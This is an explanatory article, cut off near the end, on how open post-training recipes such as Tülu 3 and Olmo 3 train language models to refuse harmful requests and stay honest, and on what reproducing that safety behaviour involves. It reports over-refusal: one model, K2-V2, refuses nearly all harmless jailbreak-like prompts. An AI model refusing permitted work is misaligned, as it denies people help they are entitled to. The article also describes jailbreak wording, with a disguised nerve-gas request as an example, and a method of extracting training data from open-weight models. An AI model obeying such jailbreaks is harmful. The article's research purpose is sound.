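# Reproducing Safety Behaviour from Open Post-Training Recipes

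## How post-training teaches a model to refuse and to be honest

To build a large language model, developers first train a neural network on trillions of words of web pages, books and code to predict what text is likely to come next. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may answer or it may continue with more questions, because both patterns are common in its training text. Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant. Developers rely on it to teach two behaviours that matter for safety: refusing requests that would help someone do harm, and being honest.

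Most companies keep their post-training data private. A few developers publish theirs, along with the code and settings, so anyone with enough computing power can run the same training and examine the resulting model.

### What the assistant should do

| Request | Answer that post-training aims for | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| "How can I kill someone and get away with it?" | Decline, and give no method | Giving a method |
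| "How can I kill a program that has frozen on my laptop?" | Explain how to force the program to quit | Declining because of the word "kill" |
| "What did Shakespeare eat on the morning he finished *Hamlet*?" | Admit that no record survives, and perhaps describe a usual breakfast of the time | Inventing a breakfast |

Refusal means declining a request because fulfilling it would help cause harm, which is the right response to the first question. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it over-refuse. For example, a model that declines every request containing "kill" correctly refuses the first question but also refuses the second, which it should answer.

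The Shakespeare question has nothing to do with harm, so admitting ignorance there is not a refusal in this sense. Datasets do not always separate refusals from admissions of ignorance. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), uses the broader word "noncompliance", which covers unsafe, incomplete and unanswerable requests, as well as requests that treat the model as a human being.

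An honest model does not assert what it internally represents as false, and it admits what it does not know. If a model learned a wrong date from its training text and repeats it, the model is mistaken but not dishonest, because it represents the date as true. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should know about the misconception but should not state it as fact in half of its answers about it. A model that faithfully imitates human text might do roughly that, so knowledge alone does not produce honesty.

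### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Olmo 3 Think 32B is convenient to follow through training because Ai2 published every stage of it. "32B" refers to the model's 32 billion weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, and "Think" means the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first phase of pretraining covered about 5.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network gives a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable.

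Two shorter phases on selected material followed, in which the developers mixed in instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. This base model had therefore already seen a good deal of assistant-like text, so base models and assistants differ less sharply than their names suggest.

Post-training proper began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example requests together with the answers to imitate. The set for the 32B model holds about 2.25 million examples. The arithmetic is that of pretraining, except that the model usually gets credit only for predicting the answer and not the request:

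$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the answer, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives each token. Training lowers this loss, which makes the example answer more probable. For the first question in the table, the example would pair the question with a written refusal. The developers hope that the model will also refuse harmful requests that no example covered.

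Most of the two million answers came from teacher models, which write answers for another model to train on. The main teachers were QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, both from Chinese developers. If a teacher answers a dubious request that another model would have declined, and no filter removes the answer, the student learns to answer such requests too.

Ettinger and colleagues ran into a limit of SFT. When they trained the finished SFT model to imitate more answers, this time from the stronger model Qwen 3 32B, its performance got worse. The same kind of answers helped once they paired each one with a worse answer to the same request.

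### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

The next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model on such pairs. Each example consists of a request and two answers, one marked better than the other. For Olmo 3 Think, this stage used 200,000 requests, and the answer from Qwen 3 32B was always marked better than the one from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. Lambert and colleagues instead collected answers from four models per request and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. They used the answer with the highest average rating as the better one and a randomly picked lower-rated answer as the worse one.

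The loss that Rafailov and colleagues derived looks forbidding but contains only a few ingredients:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \text{where } \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

- $x$ is the request, $y_w$ the preferred answer (the "winner") and $y_l$ the other one (the "loser").
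- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer $y$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model as SFT left it. The ratio $\rho(y)$ therefore measures how much more or less probable an answer has become since this stage began.
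- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the training holds the model to the reference.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

For the first question in the table, $y_w$ is a refusal and $y_l$ is a helpful murder plan. At the start the model and the reference are identical, so both ratios equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) \approx 0.69$. If, after some training, the refusal is four times as probable as before and the murder plan a quarter as probable, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the bracketed term is $0.1 \times (1.39 + 1.39) \approx 0.28$, and the loss falls to about 0.56. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly change the weights more than pairs it already orders correctly.

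The formula comes from an older and clumsier procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. There, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to earn a high reward $r$, with a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, for drifting away from the reference. That problem has an exact solution: the best model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that everything sums to 1. Solving this for the reward gives

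$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, so it cannot be computed in practice. But it depends only on the request, and under the standard statistical model of preferences (the Bradley-Terry model), the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. $Z(x)$ therefore cancels, leaving the DPO loss, which needs no separate reward model. The penalty for drifting remains, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that it is now implicit in the reference model.

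This loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall while both become less probable, as long as the worse one drops faster. It also contains no term for harm, so DPO strengthens compliance as efficiently as refusal when the preferred answer in a pair is the compliant one. Ai2 described an example in September 2026. The interpretability company Goodfire had found Olmo more willing to comply with harmful requests after preference training, and had traced part of the change to published pairs in which the preferred answer leaned towards complying.

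### Rewards that a program can check

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Each item in its data pairs a request with a way of checking the result, such as the correct solution to a maths problem or tests for code, rather than with an answer to imitate. The model writes its own answers, the checker scores them, and training makes the successful ones more probable. In the Tülu 3 version, a correct answer scores 10 points and a wrong one scores 0, with a deduction for drifting from the starting model.

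Olmo 3 Think drops the deduction and compares answers with one another. Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for each success. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts for +0.75 and each failed one for −0.25, and training makes the correct attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the comparison teaches the model nothing, so the software discards the group.

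No program can check whether a refusal was appropriate the way it can check a sum. The Tülu 3 data for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) consist of maths and instructions with checkable constraints, such as a fixed number of paragraphs. The roughly 105,000 prompts for Olmo 3 Think add coding and general chat. For chat, Ettinger and colleagues have another language model give a score between 0 and 1, so those rewards are only loosely "verifiable". Neither recipe has a separate safety category at this stage. RLVR can still change how often a model refuses, but mostly as a side effect of training for other tasks.

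### Judges and the unsafe rate

Safety tests involve thousands of answers, too many for people to read, so researchers use a judge, which is a model that labels another model's answers, for example as safe or unsafe. Lambert and colleagues use WildGuard, which labels each answer as a refusal or as compliance. Judges make mistakes, and these affect the reported numbers.

The unsafe rate is the share of answers to harmful requests that a judge labels as giving harmful help. For example, the Tülu 3 evaluation used 321 harmful requests from HarmBench, a common test. If a judge found harmful help in 16 of the answers, the unsafe rate would be about 5 per cent. A garbled reply with nothing usable in it is neither a refusal nor harmful help, so the unsafe rate can be lower than the share of answers that fail to refuse. On Ai2's own safety scores, higher means safer.

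An unsafe rate also needs a companion measure, because a model that refused every request would score perfectly on HarmBench. XSTest mixes 200 unsafe requests with 250 harmless ones that resemble them. On this test, a model that refused everything would get 200 of 450 right, or 44 per cent, which is worse than the 56 per cent for a model that never refuses.

### Changing all the weights, or only a few

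Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, and SFT and DPO are both forms of it. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. This takes a lot of memory because the computer has to hold each weight and several other numbers for it.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, needs less memory than training all of a model's weights. It freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. For a matrix $W$, LoRA trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ and uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$ (up to a scaling constant). If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If $B$ has only 16 columns and $A$ only 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000, less than 1 per cent as many. $B$ normally starts as all zeros, so the model's behaviour is unchanged until training begins. The product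 $BA$ can express only a restricted kind of change to $W$, but that is often enough to alter behaviour noticeably, and people without a data centre can adapt fairly large models this way.

### Two kinds of open release

"Open" can mean two things. A fully open release includes the model's weights, training data, code and settings. Olmo 3 is one, and Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement uses the term in much the same way. An open-weight release includes the weights but not the training data. Anyone can run and fine-tune Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but nobody outside the company can look up which examples taught it to refuse. Alibaba also did not release the base model, so outsiders cannot start post-training from the same model.

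Fully open models are the smaller group. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of 41 selected model releases up to August 2026, puts 27 in the open-weight category and 14 in the more open one. Developers are still releasing new fully open models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) both describe models whose developers published weights from successive stages of post-training. Tülu 3 falls in between, because its post-training is fully public but it starts from Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data Meta has not released.

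*Puro-2B* (2026) notes that people may have a pretraining recipe but be unable to afford to use it. Ettinger and colleagues put the computing cost of Olmo 3 Think 32B at $2.75 million, with about 47 of its 56 days spent on the base model. Post-training a small model costs far less. The final runs for the Tülu 3 model with 8 billion weights add up to 864 hours on a single high-end processor, or roughly $1,700 at the hourly price used for Olmo 3. This figure excludes failed attempts and fees for answers from commercial models, but someone who starts from the published data avoids paying for most of those again.

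At that price, outsiders can test whether following a published recipe produces a model that refuses and is honest to the same degree as the original, and whether the behaviour lasts when somebody trains the model further. Without such experiments, they would have to take both on trust.

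## What open releases publish about their safety training

Ai2 released Tülu 3 in November 2024. Anyone who wants to repeat the training can download the SFT examples, preference pairs, RLVR problems, training code and evaluation code. Lambert and colleagues also published the model from each training stage, so someone whose run turns out differently can find the stage where the difference began. Ai2's later recipes follow the same pattern.

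The training code matters as well as the data. Early on, Lambert and colleagues noticed a gap between models trained with their own software and models trained elsewhere, mostly because of how a widely used library averaged the loss. The library gave equal weight either to every token or to every example, depending on how many examples the computer processed at once. They switched to summing the loss, which gives every token equal weight. A two-sentence refusal therefore has far less influence than a two-page maths solution, and somebody who had the data but not the code could easily get that balance wrong.

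Ai2 then applied the recipe to its own base model, OLMo 2. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) report that OLMo 2's post-training data comprises 939,000 SFT examples, 378,000 preference pairs and 29,900 problems for RLVR. The SFT count matches Tülu 3's 939,344 examples.

Olmo 3 followed at the end of 2025 in two main versions, Think and Instruct. Instruct answers without writing out its reasoning first. Ai2 again published the intermediate models, so *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) could compare unsafe rates across twelve versions of the 7B model without training any of them from scratch.

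### CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak

The safety examples in all these recipes come from the same three datasets, which Ai2 researchers helped to make.

CoCoNot is the smallest of these datasets. It covers the whole range of noncompliance, so only some of its prompts are unsafe requests. It was built by drawing up a taxonomy and collecting or generating prompts for each category.

WildGuardMix began as training data for WildGuard, the judge that Ai2 uses in its safety tests. It combines plain requests and trick requests written by language models, real conversations between people and chatbots, and examples written by paid annotators. The dataset contains both harmful and harmless requests because a judge has to distinguish between them.

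WildJailbreak focuses on jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's safety training. A language model wrote them by combining plainly worded requests with tricks collected from real chat logs. The dataset covers both harmful and harmless requests, each in direct and disguised forms. For example, a disguised harmful request might ask for a scene in which a retired chemist teaches his granddaughter to make nerve gas, while its harmless counterpart would ask for the same scene with soap. The harmless counterparts are included to prevent over-refusal.

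Two of the six tests behind Ai2's safety score are the test portions of WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, so they closely resemble the training data. To keep test questions out of the training set, Lambert and colleagues searched for shared runs of eight tokens and deleted the overlapping examples. This removed 1.1 per cent of WildGuardMix, 0.7 per cent of WildJailbreak, and 5.4 per cent of a set of real conversations with GPT-4. Ai2 published the cleaned copies under separate names. Anyone who trains on the original datasets instead will include a few test questions and may get a slightly inflated score.

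### How many safety examples each recipe contains

| Recipe and stage | CoCoNot | WildGuardMix | WildJailbreak | All prompts | Share from the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, SFT | 10,983 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 939,344 | 11.8% |
| Tülu 3, DPO | 10,983 | 26,356 | 26,356 | 425,145 | 15.0% |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, SFT | 10,227 | 38,315 | 41,100 | 2,268,468 | 4.0% |
| Olmo 3 Think, DPO | 927 | 5,338 | 5,616 | 200,000 | 5.9% |
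| Olmo 3 Instruct, SFT | 10,957 | 49,373 | 49,965 | 2,152,112 | 5.1% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, DPO | 2,203 | 12,037 | 12,431 | 259,922 | 10.3% |

The counts come from Lambert and colleagues and from Ettinger and colleagues. Those in the last column are higher than the number of refusals, because many of the prompts counted there are harmless and should get a helpful answer.

Between Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 Think, the safety share of the SFT data fell from about 12 to 4 per cent, mostly because the rest of the mix more than doubled. The number of safety prompts fell by only a fifth. About 941,000 of the Olmo 3 Think examples, or 41 per cent, use prompts from OpenThoughts3, a public collection of maths, code and science problems.

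The total of 200,000 preference prompts for Olmo 3 Think applies to the 32B model, while the 7B model trained on 150,000 pairs. The Tülu 3 total covers a pool of data, and the 8B and 70B models each used part of it. Lambert and colleagues also report the same number of preference prompts, 26,356, for WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak and a maths dataset. This could be due to a sampling limit or a copying error, so it would be sensible to count the rows in the released files before relying on the figure.

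Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 Instruct from the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 Think instead of the base model, because this gave better results. Instruct was therefore trained on both sets of safety examples, which share many prompts but have different answers. Training the base model on the Instruct data alone would not reproduce the recipe.

The reinforcement learning prompts have no safety category, but they include general prompts from the Tülu 3 SFT data, 7,129 for Think and 18,955 for Instruct. About an eighth of the Tülu 3 SFT data comes from the three safety datasets. The developers describe removing prompts that were too easy, too hard or mainly about maths and code, but not safety prompts, so several hundred may remain. The model that scores chat answers compares some of them with a reference answer, and if that reference is a refusal, this stage would reward refusing. Inspecting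 the released data would show whether this happens.

The developers tried to keep harmful material out of the data other than the three safety datasets. For instance, they dropped conversations tagged as unsafe from WildChat, a large collection of real chats. This makes the safety examples fairly easy to separate from the rest, as outsiders have already done. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, started from the Olmo 3 Instruct SFT data and removed every row derived from WildGuardMix, along with every answer that opened with a refusal. Removing only the WildGuardMix rows would have left the refusals from CoCoNot and WildJailbreak.

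### Who wrote the answers

For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues kept a prompt's existing answer if a person or a leading model had written it. If the answer came from a weaker model, as in WildGuardMix, they used GPT-4o to write a new one. GPT-4o also rated the preference data, so its tendencies largely determine how readily Tülu 3 refuses borderline requests. The release includes the answers and the resulting preferences, but OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's weights or the data that produced those tendencies.

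For Olmo 3 Think, the developers reused the Tülu 3 safety prompts and had DeepSeek R1 write new answers with reasoning. The two recipes can therefore train models to respond differently to the same prompt. R1's training data are not public, but its weights are, so anyone can check how it responds.

Ettinger and colleagues then filtered the new answers, which removed 2.2 per cent of CoCoNot, 1.2 per cent of WildGuardMix and 0.8 per cent of WildJailbreak. The filters caught problems such as unfinished reasoning, mentions of other AI developers, endless repetition and passages in Chinese. For maths and code, the developers could also discard wrong answers. They list no comparable check for the safety examples, such as a judge confirming that R1 had refused the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones. Any harmful help that R1 gave may therefore still be in the data. Outsiders can do this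 check themselves by running a judge over the published file.

The preference pairs for Olmo 3 Think look even weaker as safety data, because Qwen 3 32B's answer is always labelled better than Qwen 3 0.6B's, even for harmful requests. This rule is reasonable for maths, where the larger model is usually right. But when Ettinger and colleagues tested Qwen 3 32B on the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak's test set, it refused only 12.6 per cent of them, so the preferred answer probably complies in many of the pairs built on such prompts. Consistent with this, Goodfire found published pairs that favour compliance.

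Olmo 3 Instruct uses the same method and adds pairs from a second method. About twenty models supply answers, and GPT-4.1 rates four answers for each prompt. The highest-rated answer becomes the preferred one and the lowest-rated becomes the rejected one. This second method at least involves judging each answer, though a closed model again does the judging.

### How the developers chose the final model

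Training twice with the same recipe gives slightly different models, and developers publish the one they like best. Lambert and colleagues ran the SFT stage of the 70B model with three random seeds, which determine things like the order of the examples. The average scores were 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, and they kept the third model. They published the seeds, so anyone reproducing the model can make the same choice.

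The choice of model is harder to follow in Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues tried several learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. They compared the resulting candidates on benchmarks and then in "vibe tests", where they informally judged the models' answers to questions of their own. The final SFT version of Think is a weighted average of two candidates. For Instruct, they took two DPO models into reinforcement learning, one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but did better in the vibe tests. They picked the finished model by average score, answer length and another vibe test.

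The vibe tests were a reasonable way to catch bad behaviour that the benchmarks missed, and they led the developers to prefer shorter, more usable answers. But the questions come from an internal collection, and the judgements were partly a matter of taste. If the developers dropped a candidate because it handled dubious requests badly, that choice helped make the released model safer. Someone reproducing the recipe could follow every published step, pick a different candidate and end up with a less safe model.

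### What happens if a teacher is withdrawn

When companies retire open-weight models such as DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and Qwen 3, anyone who kept a copy of the weights can still run them. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 run only on servers that OpenAI controls or licenses, so once OpenAI withdraws them, nobody outside the company can generate new answers with them.

This makes no difference to a straightforward rerun, because the answers and preferences are already in the files, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to change the recipe. Lambert and colleagues included answers from their own SFT model in the preference data so that the model would learn partly from its own good and bad attempts, which is why the 8B and 70B models have separate preference sets. To apply the method faithfully to another base model, one would have to collect that model's answers and have GPT-4o rate them. Without GPT-4o,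 one would have to use either pairs that contain a different model's attempts or a judge with different standards.

Ettinger and colleagues came closest to testing such a replacement while preparing Olmo 3 Instruct. They took the preference method from Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and used newer models to write the answers. This did not improve the average over nine benchmarks, which was 55.4, compared with 55.5 for the old OLMo 2 data. They suspected that the new models were all so good that the better and worse answers differed little. When they included answers from weak models and always used the worst answer as the rejected one, the average rose to 57.4. They also tried GPT-5 as the judge, but GPT-4.1 worked better.

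A newer teacher is not necessarily better, and replacing one may require changes elsewhere in the recipe. But none of the nine benchmarks measures refusal, so a new judge could change which requests the model refuses without changing the average score.

Old answers may also suit a new model poorly. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes an Ai2 model that has a different internal design from Olmo 3 but was post-trained on Olmo 3's data. The new model did better than Olmo 3 on knowledge but worse on long reasoning problems, and the developers expect that adapting the data would help. They left the effect on safety for later work.

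Developers can depend less on closed teacher models by having the model in training write its own answers. *How I Aligned Your Model* describes building preference data by sampling three of the model's answers to each harmful prompt and having GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, label them. If the model refused in one answer and gave unsafe help in another, the two became a pair. This method doesn't need an outside teacher to write refusals, but the model must already refuse some of the time. Anyone can keep a copy of the judge, since its weights are open.

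### Other open releases

Readers can learn little about a release's safety data from a general label such as "open source". All 24 indicators in the audit *What Carries Forward?* concern pretraining, so a release could do well on every one even if its developers published nothing about how they taught the model to refuse requests.

The table below compares the Ai2 recipes with *Apertus 1.5*, which comes from a group of Swiss public institutions.

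| Release | Post-training data and code | Safety data | Who writes and rates the answers | Developer's safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Both public | Three named datasets with counts | Mostly GPT-4o for new safety answers; GPT-4o rates | Six, all in use during development |
| OLMo 2 (2024) | Both public | Taken over from Tülu 3 | Largely as in Tülu 3 | The same six |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Both public | The same three datasets with new counts | DeepSeek R1 for Think; Qwen 3 models for preference pairs; GPT-4.1 also rates for Instruct | The same six and four more kept for the end |
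| Olmo Hybrid (2026) | Builds on Olmo 3 data | From Olmo 3 | As in Olmo 3 | Effect of the new design left for later |
| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | Both public | No separate safety dataset in the list of releases | A pool of models writes answers for preference data; another model rates them | Safety benchmarks, over-refusal tests and manual tests before release |

The Apertus 1.5 developers go further than Ai2 by publishing a charter of principles that they use in training, so outsiders can compare the model's behaviour with a written standard. They also publish the whole pool of rated answers from which they built the preference pairs, so a reproducer can form different pairs without new model ratings. Their manual tests covered areas such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking and sexual abuse. Ai2's counts list safety datasets by name, but Apertus 1.5 has no such list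 to help someone remove or enlarge the safety portion.

Several other open projects concentrate on reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues describe OpenThoughts3 as an SFT-only recipe, and its answers come from QwQ-32B. Olmo 3 uses its maths, code and science subsets, which contain no safety category. SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face, adds preference training but no reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 also uses a published set of coding problems from NVIDIA's Nemotron project.

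Ettinger and colleagues ran their own safety tests on models from some of these projects. OpenThinker3 7B, which was trained on OpenThoughts3, scored 31.6 out of 100, compared with 70.7 for Olmo 3 Think 7B. Models that share a project name can score very differently. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 scored 72.1, while its OpenReasoning Nemotron 7B scored only 30.3.

K2-V2 70B, a fully open model from the LLM360 project, had an average score of 88.5, the highest in its comparison group. But it answered only 5.7 per cent of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak's test set. It had evidently learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, and the average doesn't show this. If a developer publishes only the average, people trying to reproduce the model's safety behaviour will have a misleading target.

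### Recovering post-training data from a model

Even when a developer keeps the data private, others can recover some of it from an open-weight model. Barbero and colleagues did this using the chat format, which has special markers to show where the user's and assistant's turns begin. Developers usually introduce these markers only in post-training. The researchers gave the model the opening of this format, up to the marker that begins the user's turn, and let it continue. The model generated a question and often an answer, and many of these were close to examples from its training.

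Barbero and colleagues could confirm that OLMo 2 leaks training data because that data is public. They generated a million samples with OLMo 2 13B and looked for the training example nearest to each, using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They conservatively estimate that matching by characters misses at least nine tenths of what leaks. For instance, one generated arithmetic question differed from a training example mainly in its incorrect answer options. The character comparison gave a similarity of 0.70, below the usual threshold of 0.9, while the embeddings gave 0.99.

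To test whether the recovered data could replace the original data, they first repeated the SFT stage of OLMo 2 7B with the published data and came within about three percentage points of the released model on all eight benchmarks. Then they trained the same base model on about 930,000 extracted examples, after some cleaning with Google's Gemini 2.5. This model did better on school maths problems (78 against 74 per cent) and worse on harder ones (17 against 21 per cent). Its largest loss was in following precise instructions (50 against 66 per cent). On the other five benchmarks it stayed within about four points or did better.

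Barbero and colleagues present safety as one possible use of extracted data, but none of the eight benchmarks measures refusal. They suspect that the instruction-following result reflects too few extracted examples of that kind, and safety examples could be missing in the same way. The model reproduced some training examples much more readily than others, especially ones that occurred in several versions or resembled pretraining text. One could check whether refusals survive by counting them in the extracted data and testing the retrained model on harmful requests.

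The method requires control over the chat format, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model has but users of closed models normally lack. A company that releases a model's weights but withholds its safety data may therefore still expose part of that data, though without the labels and counts that make the Ai2 releases easy to study.

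## What counts as reproducing a safety behaviour

Barbero and colleagues' rerun of OLMo 2 7B's SFT stage came close to the released model on benchmarks. Similar benchmark performance is one of several things that "reproducing" a model can mean, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

### Four claims

Suppose a developer publishes a complete recipe and a model with an unsafe rate of 4 per cent. An outside group could then do any of the following.

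| Name | What the group does | What a matching result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun | Repeats the training with the same base model, data, order and seed | The published files produce the released model |
| Reseeded rerun | Follows the same recipe on the same base model with a new seed | The recipe gives this behaviour reliably, and the released model was not a lucky draw |
| Transferred recipe | Applies the recipe to a different base model | The behaviour comes mainly from the post-training |
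| Fresh test | Gives the released model or a rerun new prompts and uses another judge | The low unsafe rate is not a quirk of one test |

An exact rerun could succeed even if the released model was a fluke. If only one seed in ten gives a model that refuses well, and the developer happened to publish that seed, an exact rerun will reproduce the result, but most people who follow the recipe with their own seeds will get a less safe model. The result could also depend on the test. Every seed might give an unsafe rate of 4 per cent on the developer's test and 15 per cent on somebody else's.

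Which claim matters depends on what the reproduction is for. An auditor who suspects that a developer left some data out of the release needs an exact rerun, while a company that wants to use the safety data for its own model cares more about whether the recipe works on that model.

### The argument from openness

People often take it for granted that publishing a recipe makes a model's safety reproducible. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

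1. The published data, code and settings fix the training, so only chance separates one run from another.
2. Chance has little effect, so runs of the same recipe end up about equally safe.
3. The safety test captures the behaviour, so models with the same score treat harmful requests alike.

If these premises are true, anyone who follows the recipe will get a model about as safe as the original. The argument has some force, since outsiders cannot even attempt this with a closed model. But experiments can check each premise, and the one about the test is the weakest.

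### Repeating the same run

An exact rerun often produces different weights, because computers round after every addition and the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the two 4s are added first, they make 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train these models, add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from run to run. The differences are tiny at first, but they can grow because every training step builds on the one before.

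*From Acting to Learning* (2026), a study of AI agents that keep learning from experience, reports repeating four training runs with the same starting weights, recipe and physical GPUs. All four repeats ended with different weights from the original runs. The agents' success rate stayed the same in one repeat, rose by 1.6 points in another, and fell by 1.6 and 4.7 points in the other two. Two stored models got exactly the same scores when retested, which suggests that the differences came from training rather than testing. Four repeats are not many, and the tasks had nothing to do with refusing, but publishing a seed evidently does not guarantee that others will get the same model.

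The order of the training data is easier to recover. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reconstructed it for the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining, to test whether one can tell from a model that a particular document was in its training data. They repeated this part of pretraining with Ai2's seed but replaced about 0.2 per cent of the pieces of text with documents they chose, and used Ai2's released run as the control. They then put both models through the official post-training (SFT on OLMo 2's version of the Tülu 3 data, DPO on the published pairs and two rounds of RLVR), using the same data in the same order with the same seeds.

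So a university group ran a whole Ai2 post-training recipe from the published files, which supports the first premise in a practical sense. Banaei and colleagues did not test whether an exact rerun matches the original, though. They needed a pair of models with identical post-training, so they compared their two models with each other and not with Ai2's released Instruct model. They measured the probability each model assigns to particular documents, and none of their eight research questions concerns refusal. They plan to release the post-trained models, and anyone could then run a refusal test on those and on Ai2's own.

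Someone reproducing a model could easily miss a detail. The Instruct model that Ai2 released comes from step 2,000 of the second RLVR round, which continues past that step. Someone who had all the right data but let the training run to the end would get a slightly different model.

### Changing the seed

There is little direct evidence of how much the unsafe rate varies between runs that differ only in their seed. The three SFT runs of Tülu 3 70B differed by as much as 2.6 points in average benchmark score. For the 8B model, the averages with different seeds ranged only from 59.8 to 60.1. Lambert and colleagues give no separate safety figure for either model's runs.

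The narrow range of averages at 8B could hide larger differences in safety between runs. If safety is one of twelve tests in the average, a 3.6-point change in the safety score moves the average by only 0.3 points, which is the whole range for the 8B model. Two of those runs could therefore differ noticeably in what they refuse without the difference showing in the published numbers. The wider range at 70B also suggests that one should not estimate a large model's seed noise from a small model.

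Picking the best seed also makes a published score harder to match. For the 70B model, Lambert and colleagues kept the best of three runs. A faithful rerun with a new seed is as likely to be the best as any of those three, so it will score lower than the published model three times out of four. Whether it will also be less safe depends on how closely safety follows the average score, which nobody can tell from the published figures.

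In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) studied how the seed affects a model's internal activity. They ran the same short SFT on Qwen3-1.7B four times, using LoRA and 900 examples of calling software functions, and changed only the seed. They then split the activity in each of two layers into about 33,000 features and listed the 10,000 pairs of features that were most strongly active together. The distance between two lists was 0 if they were identical and 1 if they had nothing in common. The trained models were about 0.06 from the base model and 0.034 to 0.038 from one another, so two runs of the same recipe were more than half as far apart as either was from the base model.

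After 29 training steps of DPO, the models were nearly as far from one another (0.030 to 0.033) as from the base model (0.032 to 0.036). These were light training runs on a narrow task, and models that differ internally may still refuse the same requests, so the distances cannot be converted into unsafe rates. They are still a reason for caution about studies that compare one released model with its base model and attribute every internal difference to the recipe.

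Chen and colleagues also point out that the number of reruns limits what a comparison of ranks can show, which applies directly to safety scores. Suppose the released model is safer than each of four reruns. If all five came from the same process, each would be equally likely to be the safest, so the released model would rank first one time in five by chance. In general, comparing ranks with $k$ reruns cannot give a p-value below $1/(k+1)$, however large the gap in scores, so reaching the usual 5 per cent level takes 19 reruns. Someone who assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution can use fewer, but must then estimate their spread from a handful of models.

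On some measures, a new seed makes little difference. Banaei and colleagues compared two of Ai2's own runs of the late pretraining stage that used the same data in a different order. On documents that neither run had seen, the probability per token typically differed by less than 1 per cent, and the average difference was almost zero. Refusals may be more sensitive, because the opening words often decide whether a model refuses or complies. A small change in the probability of one early token can therefore turn a refusal into compliance, or the reverse.

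### Changing the base model

People who reuse an open recipe usually have their own base model, so they need to know whether the recipe transfers to it. Two projects have tested this with the data for Olmo 3 Instruct.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four models with 6.9 billion weights each. The models differed in how their pretraining text portrayed AI systems. All four then got the same SFT and DPO with Ai2's data, including the examples from CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak.

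They followed the recipe closely in some respects and loosely in others:

- They left out reinforcement learning.
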